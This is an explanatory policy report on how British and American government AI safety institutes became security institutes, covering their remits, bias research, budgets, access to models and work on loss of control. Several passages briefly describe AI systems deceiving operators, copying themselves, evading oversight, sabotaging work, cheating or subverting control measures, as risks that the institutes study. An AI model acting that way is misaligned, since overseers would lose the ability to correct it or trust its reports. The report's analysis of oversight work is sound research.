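# Whether AI safety advocates gained or lost when government AI safety institutes became security institutes

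## What changed when governments renamed their AI safety institutes?

Government AI safety institutes examine advanced AI systems and report the dangers they find to officials. Britain launched the first in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. In February 2025, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce replaced the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026, that center has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

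Along with the names, both governments rewrote the institutes' stated remits, brought in new partner agencies, and made national security the declared purpose, together with fighting crime in Britain. These changes make up the security reframing. People still disagree about whether it helped or hurt AI safety advocates, meaning the people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Much of the disagreement stems from what the institutes originally promised to do.

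### The remits of 2023

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced AISI a week before the summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised that it would test new models for everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The government's launch release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, identified the most extreme risk as humanity losing control of AI completely and added that the institute would test models before and after their release.

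The fullest account of the plan is a paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time, presented to Parliament. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI would evaluate models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. DSIT expected the early evaluations to cover four areas:

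- Dual-use capabilities, which means how far a model could help someone commit cyber crime, obtain weapons or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- System safety and security, or how well a model's safeguards stand up to people who try to break them.
- Loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Testers would look for warning signs such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself.

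DSIT also said that AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its research team came from the earlier £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government said it would maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, provided the need continued.

The American plan was similarly broad. At President Joe Biden's direction, the US Department of Commerce placed the new institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards (US Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, a trade press report, listed the institute's tasks as standards for the safety, security and testing of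 models, standards for marking AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also listed work on privacy and against algorithmic discrimination. A year later the department reported that the institute had staff, a consortium of about 280 members and agreements with leading AI companies, and that it had completed one test of a new model before its release.

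### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He explained it in a press release that day and, on 24 February, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee and a written statement to Parliament.

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The first subject that the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named for the team was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In the letter, Kyle (2025) listed the institute's other partners as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research arm), the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the National Cyber Security Centre.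 He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. Some of this predated the new name. DSIT had written in 2023 that AISI would draw on defence and national security specialists and that open-source systems were within its scope, and Kyle described the work with the defence laboratory as already under way.

Kyle's wording on what the institute would leave out varied. In the press release and the letter, the institute "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025), in the written statement *AI Security Institute*, was milder, saying the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The first version reads as an instruction to stop something, and the second as a description of how things already stood. In both versions he assigned these subjects to other DSIT programmes: the Fairness Innovation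 Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely. He did not mention the rest of the 2023 heading on societal impacts, such as manipulation, privacy and trust in institutions, so it was unclear from his words whether that work would continue.

Kyle also insisted that nothing of substance had changed. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in his written statement he presented the new name as a better match for priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired AISI since its launch, likewise said that it had focused on security from the start. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, set Kyle's assurance beside Sunak's promise of 2023 and the department's statement about bias. Kyle's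 assurance is wrong about the founding remit, because biased outputs and systemic discrimination fell under one of the four areas that DSIT had listed. It could still be right about daily practice. DSIT had written only that the early evaluations would "likely" cover those areas, which is poor evidence of how staff later spent their time.

For AI safety advocates, the most important passage comes near the end of both the letter and the statement. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and accepted that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the renamed institute's remit, but less prominently than before. Every example Kyle gave of the institute's main focus, from chemical weapons to fraud, was a misuse risk, in which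 people deliberately use AI to attack, defraud or abuse others.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In November 2026, the institute's website described its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That description mentions neither security nor crime, and would have suited the institute equally well in 2023.

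### The United States, June 2025

The United States renamed its institute after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and signed his own, which called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*. The institute's staff expected some kind of overhaul. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that would have kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's duties largely the same.

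The version Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick released on 3 June dropped the word. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", said innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", and promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The remit's six clauses are more precise.

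1. CAISI would help write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and would help industry develop voluntary standards. The 2023 plan had put safety alongside security here.
2. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical threats as the examples. This clause kept the testing of frontier models alive. It also left loss of control in doubt, since nobody can easily demonstrate such a risk before it happens.
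3. It would assess American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI.
4. It would look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or enter a system.
5. It would coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
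6. It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

Lutnick did not explicitly rule out work on bias, as Kyle had done, but his list no longer included discrimination and privacy. He also included nothing like Kyle's paragraph on risks from the models themselves, and mentioned covert behaviour only as a concern about adversaries' systems. The sixth clause was a sharper break, because Akin Gump had noted in 2023 that the US institute would collaborate with similar bodies abroad, whereas CAISI was to resist rules that foreign governments might write. Lutnick still used the word "safe" in conversation. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that, a week before the announcement, he said people wanted somewhere to go and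 ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that the government was "not going to regulate it".

### "Super Intelligence", autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations, contracts, grants and historical documents may stay as they are. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the order in full. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the White House's stated reason was that "artificial" suggests mere imitation of human intelligence. Trump said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial."

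NIST complied quickly. It last updated its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. By 12 October Reuters was using the name CAISSI, in a report that CNA ran as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center's formal duties did not change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six clauses of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

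The new name can mislead. As Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explained, researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that is better than humans at every conceivable mental task, the prospect that worries many AI safety advocates most. Under the order, "SI" means anything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, however simple. CAISSI therefore has no new duty to study superintelligence in the researchers' sense. That could change, since Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

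### What "safety" and "security" cover

In 2023, DSIT defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affected one person or the whole world. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. By 2025, Kyle was using "security" more loosely to mean protecting the country and its citizens from people who would use AI against them.

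Under the 2023 definition, a recruitment system that marks down applicants from one ethnic group is a safety problem, even if nobody designed it to do so or tampered with it. Officials whose job is national security could pass over it, since there is no attacker and no threat to the state. If a foreign intelligence service stole a powerful model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy, that would plainly be a security problem. A tester who only checks how the model behaves towards its users may miss the theft, because the model has not misbehaved.

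Loss of control fits neither example neatly. Its possible scale makes it a matter of national security, but there is no enemy behind it, and an official trained to look for hostile actors might not consider the system itself. A security institute will work on it only if someone in charge decides that it counts as a security issue. Kyle decided that it did, while Lutnick's six clauses leave the question open. Structural risk, which is harm from the way AI changes institutions, markets and the balance of power, poses a similar problem because there is no single faulty model or attacker to blame.

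### Safety advocates and ethics groups

AI safety advocates include academic researchers, employees of AI companies, think-tank staff and campaigners. They share a concern with catastrophic risk, the chance of mass harm through weapons, large cyber attacks or systems that escape human control, but they often disagree about remedies. Some want governments to test models and publish the results. Others want to stop companies from building superintelligence at all, which is the aim of a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward with a colleague in the House.

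AI ethics groups are researchers and organisations that deal mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and unaccountable corporate power. One example is the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on the social effects of data and AI. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, expressed disappointment at Kyle's announcement and described a government "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Many people belong to both the ethics and safety camps, and both camps have reason to want outsiders to check what AI companies claim about their products.

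The British institute's 2023 remit covered societal impacts, which mattered to the ethics groups, and loss of control, which mattered to the safety advocates. In February 2025 Kyle removed part of the societal impacts remit and kept loss of control. On paper, then, British safety advocates lost nothing directly, though they could still lose indirectly, for instance through estranged allies or new dependence on the security services. American safety advocates had more to object to in the text itself, because Lutnick did not mention loss of control.

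### How to judge a gain or a loss

Safety advocates wanted roughly five things from these bodies in 2023 and 2024, and the governments had promised most of them.

Advocates' aims included a skilled public staff who could verify AI evaluations. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admitted in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that governments could not verify the results.

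They also wanted access to models before release so that an outside body could check them, which is usually called pre-deployment testing. A warning about a dangerous capability is much less useful once the public has the model. LBC's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* reported that Sunak said at Bletchley that people would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". After the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that the companies present had agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

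Third, DSIT promised to share its findings with regulators, other governments and the public, but only where it judged this safe and appropriate, which gave officials wide discretion to withhold them.

AISI lacked the fourth, power to act, from the beginning. It could not block a release, and the companies' cooperation was voluntary. Sunak thought that "binding requirements" would probably have to come later. The reframing therefore took away no legal powers, and could only have changed the chance of such powers being introduced later.

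Finally, they wanted international cooperation. Sunak said that every country at the 2023 summit, including the United States and China, had signed a joint statement on the risks (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). AISI became the secretariat for Bengio's international report. Government institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

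Whether advocates gained or lost depends on what would probably have happened without the reframing. Comparing the five before and after the renaming would not settle the matter, because governments, budgets and the technology all changed in the same period. Trump had revoked the order that the US AI Safety Institute was there to help carry out, so closure was a real possibility. CAISI looks like a gain compared with closure, but a loss compared with the draft that Axios described, which kept "safety" in the name and left the old duties largely intact. In Britain, the most likely alternative was perhaps the same institute with the same staff under its old name, so the reframing would count as a gain only if it brought AISI some benefit.

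Later events are just as hard to attribute to the renaming. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may have raised its standing, but it coincided with a new prime minister and a general reorganisation of departments. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found CAISSI without a permanent leader and with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Its money troubles could be due to its security role, the administration's dislike of regulation, or neglect it would have suffered under any name. AP also reported that the center was growing closer to the White House. Critics feared political interference with its findings, while others hoped for more prominence and perhaps more money.

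## How much bias and ethics work did the institutes do, and what became of it?

Ethics groups treated the British renaming as a retreat from work on bias, while Kyle told Parliament that AISI's priorities had not changed. Kyle was mostly right on the facts, since AISI published tests for bias only once, in February 2024, and had turned to other subjects well before he renamed it. He was much less convincing about where the bias work would go next. The American case is harder to judge because NIST has disclosed little about what its partners did.

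### Britain before the renaming

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations, with three case studies on misuse, bias and autonomous systems. The bias study had two parts. The first repeated an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who had found that image generators fall back on stereotypes when a prompt describes a person's character or circumstances. AISI gave the same prompts to a wider variety of newer models and kept the first 12 images from each. The newer models produced better images but with the same stereotypes. In some cases, the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

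For the second part, AISI designed its own test. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with different school subjects, hobbies and personalities, then had a language model act as the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs and compared the answers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. AISI chose careers because a user who followed the advice could end up earning less, whereas many earlier tests had measured bias without tying it to a concrete harm.

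The result is striking, but the evidence is thin. AISI gave figures for only one pair of profiles and did not name the model. It had prepared the study as a demonstration for the Bletchley summit, and it said those demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to present robust research.

AISI does not seem to have followed the study up in public. It promised more work on societal impacts, but with "a particular focus" on psychological and epistemic effects, meaning effects on people's state of mind and beliefs. Staffing changes that month fitted this focus. Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the societal impacts work. He also announced that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic bias whom AISI had named as a research director the previous October, would not continue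 in that role. Hogarth said this was partly to let her concentrate on other projects, so her departure is weak evidence of a deliberate change of direction.

In February 2024 AISI had four areas of testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. In May, AISI's *Fourth progress report* gave its first published test results, which covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Societal impacts was the only one of the four areas without results. In October, the examples of societal impacts in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* were whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe and beneficial. In November, *Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. It still listed "the impacts on society"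 among the targets of the tests, but did not mention bias, fairness or discrimination.

The AI Security Institute lists 25 blog posts from February 2024 up to the renaming. One introduces the approach to evaluations that includes the bias study. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the other 24 is about bias. By this count, bias made up at most a few per cent of the institute's output. The count is a crude measure because it leaves out research papers, staff time and confidential tests, and Ilott and Leung said that AISI could not publish all its results.

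At the renaming, Hogarth said that the focus "from the start has been on security" (Sims, *UK’s AI Safety Institute “recast” to become UK AI Security Institute*), which fits awkwardly with this record. A year earlier he had described AISI's first major project as "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems", which means studying the technology together with the people and institutions that use it, and he had listed societal impacts as one of its four parts. DSIT's founding paper also counts against his claim. It listed biased outputs and discrimination as things to test for, suggested that AISI might build techniques for finding bias in training data, and said that the societal evaluations would draw on outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

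A fairer version of Hogarth's claim is that DSIT had put both safety and security in scope in 2023, and that by early 2024 AISI had already narrowed its misuse work to cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Most of the staff's published testing was therefore on subjects a security official would recognise. The exceptions were Summerfield's group and the work on autonomous systems, which counts as security only in the broad sense that Kyle later gave the word.

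### The grants

AISI also funded outside research. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes a scheme AISI opened for "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the services and institutions that adopt AI. The scheme was worth £8.5 million, including £4 million in its first phase, with up to £200,000 for each project. Applications closed on 26 November 2024, almost three months before the renaming.

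The winners were announced in April 2025, under the institute's new name. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 teams applied, outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. No project has bias, fairness or discrimination in its title, but some may still address them, since one deals with "ethically informed" use of AI in the public sector and another with AI in judicial decisions.

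Several of the funded projects cover subjects that AI ethics groups have long worked on. Queen Mary University of London was to study how workplaces can counter the risks of AI. The University of Southampton and its partners would study models that can work out where someone took a photograph, which threatens privacy. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, received a grant to study AI-made disinformation during security incidents. The security institute was still funding work on privacy, labour and misinformation two months after ministers had told it not to focus on bias. It is impossible to tell from the list whether the new name affected the selection, because AISI wrote the call before the change and announced the results after it.

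Since then AISI has kept teams for human influence and societal resilience, which study persuasion and other effects on society. Judging again by titles and summaries, none of the blog posts it had listed by the end of October 2026 is about bias.

### Where Kyle sent the bias work

Kyle had assured Parliament that DSIT dealt with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended the next month.

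It was a single round of grants. A DSIT unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had opened it in October 2023 with up to £400,000 to give, as described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The final sum was a little over £465,000, spread over four projects. AP's figures imply that AISI spends about $80 million a year, which is more than a hundred times as much. In DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published that December, the department reported what the four teams had done:

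- Coefficient Systems, a software company, and a partner tested nine language models as screeners of job applications. They generated nearly identical CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and had each model rank them 200 times for each of four jobs. The models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction changed with the job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post.
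- King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. On more than 10,000 patient records it did worse for people with short medical files, who included younger patients. The hospital data behind the model also under-represented women. The team redesigned the model to reduce these faults, and clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90% of test cases.
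- The Open University looked for bias in the system it uses to predict which students need help, and found varying levels of gender and disability bias across its modules.
- The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial news. It found no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, but it did find inconsistent results on real news.

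DSIT concluded that all four teams had found "some level of bias", which is generous in the case of FinBERT, but the projects were useful and more thorough than AISI's demonstration. Three of the teams examined specialised systems already in use or on trial. Only the CV project tested general-purpose language models, the kind that AISI evaluates. None of the projects tested new frontier models before deployment, and a developer about to release one would have had no reason to send it to a grant scheme for universities and small firms.

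Ministers then named no second round of the Challenge. In July 2025 Clark, a junior minister, answered a question about gender bias by saying that the department had "recently concluded" the Challenge (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In November her successor, Narayan, pointed to data protection and equality law and the regulators who enforce them, and said AISI's role was to deal with risks to national security (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Narayan gave much the same answer on 24 December, again referring to the Challenge in the past tense.

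The second destination, AI assurance, lasted longer, at least officially. In her July answer Clark called it a "key pillar" of the government's plans. But assurance means checking that an AI system works as its supplier claims and is fit to use, and bias is only one thing an assurance firm might check. Clark's only example of assurance work on bias was the Challenge that had just ended.

The government had also dissolved the unit that ran the Challenge, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had been renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. On 22 January 2025, about three weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, the unit announced that its work would pass to other teams (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2025, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*). Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told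 Parliament that the unit's main areas were now "embedded across DSIT". In a second answer, Murray (2025) explained that public sector work on responsible AI, for instance, had joined the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services. DSIT had said in 2023 that AISI's societal evaluations would build on the centre.

Burnham's reorganisation of July 2026 split DSIT's functions among three departments, according to the technology policy newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (Information Matters, 2026). By then the grant scheme, the unit and the department behind Kyle's assurance had all gone. Some of their staff and duties presumably survive elsewhere, but there is no longer one obvious place to ask about them.

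That leaves the regulators, which do have legal powers over discrimination. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's equality and data protection watchdogs, both advised the Challenge's teams, and both say AI remains among their concerns. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In February 2026 they told a parliamentary committee that legal powers alone would not be enough and that they needed more money and closer cooperation, so they could not have taken over AISI's former remit without help.

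### The American consortium

In the United States, the answer depends mainly on a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. NIST set it up alongside the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 to collect outside advice on how to measure AI safety.

In March 2025, three months before Lutnick replaced the institute, Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's consortium a revised agreement. It dropped "AI fairness", "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills NIST sought, and asked members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". The new wording echoes Trump's January order, which had nothing to do with chemical weapons or hostile states. Fairness would probably have disappeared from the agreement even if the institute had kept its old name.

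The White House went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Fairness and discrimination are not on the list, and a company can still test its hiring software for bias. But the framework has influence because firms copy its vocabulary into their own policies, so deleting terms from it could change what they think they should check.

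NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026 as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, again without the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the relaunch to another recommendation in the Action Plan, that the consortium should help develop a science of measurement to "promote the development of AI". Existing members could stay if they signed an amendment accepting the changes, and NIST would admit new members with relevant technical skills on a first-come, first-served basis. One of six task groups would deal with bias and other limitations of generative tools, and another with chemical and biological security. The other four would cover testing AI systems, the science behind such measurements, the risks and effects of AI, and documentation cards, which are standard summaries of what a model or dataset is for and how it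 behaves.

Bias was back as the subject of one of the six groups a little over a year after NIST had reportedly dropped fairness. It is unclear what NIST means by bias. The group might study discrimination by race or sex, political slant, or statistical error, and officials in this administration have mostly used the word for political slant. Only the group's results will show which meaning applies. Chemical and biological security is the only one of the six subjects that is clearly a matter of national security.

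FedScoop noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is also unclear what the relaunch replaced and whether members did any useful work on discrimination in 2024.

### Lost work and lost permission

In Britain, the renaming stopped very little work on bias because AISI had largely dropped the subject by mid-2024, under the Conservative government that founded it. Kyle's announcement did not transfer any team or budget to another programme, and the main scheme he pointed to was about to close.

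AISI lost permission to do bias work. No other British body, regulators and grant schemes included, had AISI's early access to frontier models from several leading companies. DSIT had written in 2023 that AISI's areas of interest were likely to expand as it grew. A larger AISI might have returned to the career advice test and run it on each new model before release, though nobody can say how likely that was. After February 2025, doing so would have gone against a minister's published instruction.

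As far as anyone outside NIST can tell, the American changes are mostly changes of wording, and some of the old wording has since returned with an uncertain meaning. The changes came more from the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes than from its interest in security, so safety advocates cannot fairly blame the security reframing for most of the fairness work lost there.

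The British programme was small. If bias took up a few per cent of AISI's published work, dropping it freed few researchers and little money for anything else.

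## Did the narrower remit protect work on catastrophic risk?

The narrower remit may have protected this work a little. AISI's research on loss of control grew quickly after February 2025, and ministers kept the subject among their priorities. But AI models became much more capable over the same period, and the largest recent increase in funding came in October 2026, after a run of serious incidents. Dropping work on bias freed few researchers, so saved effort can't explain much of any gain.

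### The argument from focus

Put at its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. Skilled staff and ministers' attention are scarce. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from 2026, put the top salary below senior leadership at £145,000, and many recruits had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. An institute that looked into every harm from AI would stretch these people thinly and give ministers more warnings than they could act on.
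2. A short list of severe risks is easier to test. Testers can see whether a model completed a simulated cyber attack. To say whether its career advice was fair, they first have to settle a dispute about values.
3. Security partners know things that outside researchers do not. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps usually defeat an amateur, and governments keep much of that secret. The AI Security Institute made a similar point in October 2024, under its old name, when it wrote that state evaluators could bring national security expertise to their tests.
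4. Companies will share more with a body that does not judge speech. A company that hands over an unreleased model takes a risk, and the risk is greater if a finding about bias could start a political row.

The argument is strongest as a prediction. As AISI grew, any scandal over a chatbot's answers might have tempted a minister to add another subject to its remit, and Kyle's sentence about bias gave the institute a reason to refuse.

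AISI's later output counts against the idea that the narrower remit protected work on catastrophic risk. Kyle added a criminal misuse team in the same announcement that dropped bias, so the list of subjects changed without getting much shorter. Fraud and child abuse images are serious, but far from catastrophic risks. AISI has since published work on office workers' productivity, on chatbots that flatter their users, and on whether chatbots admit to being machines. Some of this helps safety advocates, who have reason to care about manipulation, but a strict rule limiting AISI to severe risks would have excluded much of it.

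The AI Security Institute's security connections were also older than its name. Its May 2024 progress report listed among its advisers Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. The ties became closer after the name changed. The institute published joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became its interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described his appointment as cementing the focus on national security. Outsiders cannot easily check whether these ties improved the institute's tests, because the most useful contributions would be secret.

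### Money, staff and tests

The figures below come from sources of unequal quality. The 2024 budget comes from Longterm Wiki, the weakest source. The later budget comes from *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. The newest sum is from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The running total of models is from BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, which summarizes an AISI report. Most of the rest comes from AISI itself.

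| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £50m a year (Longterm Wiki) | Award of £240m (Mint) | About £66m a year (Mint), with a further £120m announced in October (HM Treasury) |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May | — | Roughly 100 employees in May (The Indian Express); more than 100 technical staff in October (AISI) |
| Models evaluated | 16 in the year to November | More than 30 in total since late 2023 (BABL AI) | — |
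| Examples tested before public release | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Research grants | Systemic safety scheme opened, worth £8.5m | 20 systemic safety grants; Challenge Fund opened | 60 alignment projects, from a fund of £27m |

The £240 million looks like several years' budget rather than a sudden increase, since it would last a little under four years at £66 million a year. Because DSIT promised in 2023 to maintain funding, AISI would probably have received most of this money under its old name. If the wiki's figure is right, the annual budget rose by about a third, some of which is inflation.

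Technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and October 2026. Earlier growth was proportionally much faster. According to the AI Security Institute, DSIT had one AI researcher in June 2023 and AISI had more than 30 within a year.

AISI did not test models at a faster rate after its first year. It evaluated 16 in that year, and its total of a little over 30 by December 2025 implies about 15 in the next 13 months. The count doesn't reflect how thoroughly AISI tested each model, and the tests became more demanding. By 2026, one test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, The Indian Express reported. The totals also combine models that AISI saw before release with models that were already public, so they are a poor guide to pre-deployment testing.

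Access to models before release is harder to get, and it has depended on politics unrelated to bias. Ilott and Leung reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all working with AISI in its first year, when bias was still formally in the remit. After the renaming, AISI deepened its agreement with Google DeepMind and added one with Microsoft. Then in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep further models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

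AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access. In October Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The reported reasons for the September refusals concerned nationality, so staying silent about bias does not help a British institute when American officials want access first.

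### Research on loss of control

A month after Kyle's announcement, AISI was hiring for three teams, which it described in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The Safeguards Analysis team would look for ways to stop people from misusing models. The other two teams would work on loss of control. The Control team would design precautions that still work if a model deliberately tries to get round them, such as having other systems or people check what it does. The Alignment team would study how to make models do what people intend, because AISI expected control methods to fail once models became too capable for human auditors to follow.

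The same post announced the Challenge Fund, which offered academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. AISI also said the loss-of-control teams needed separate methods because safeguards against misuse are "not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". For example, a filter that blocks requests for bomb recipes does not protect against a model that is working against its own operator.

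In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT, offered none. She said the institute focused on "the most serious emerging risks from AI" and listed cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems". Her list repeats, almost word for word, the research agenda AISI had published that May, and it still includes autonomous systems, though in last place.

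That research agenda also sets out how AISI chooses its subjects. It considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. An AI system that escaped human control could therefore qualify by the scale of the harm alone, even without a hostile state or a criminal behind it.

The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough idea of where its effort went. The institute listed 72 posts between the renaming and the end of October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, just under 20 are about models acting against instructions, for example by evading oversight, sabotaging work, cheating or copying themselves, or about ways of preventing this. About as many are about cyber attacks, biological misuse, crime, or the safeguards against them. Of the 25 posts from before the renaming, only one is plainly about loss of control. Sorting the posts is a matter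 of judgement, and the institute keeps some of its work private, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the security label pushed loss of control aside.

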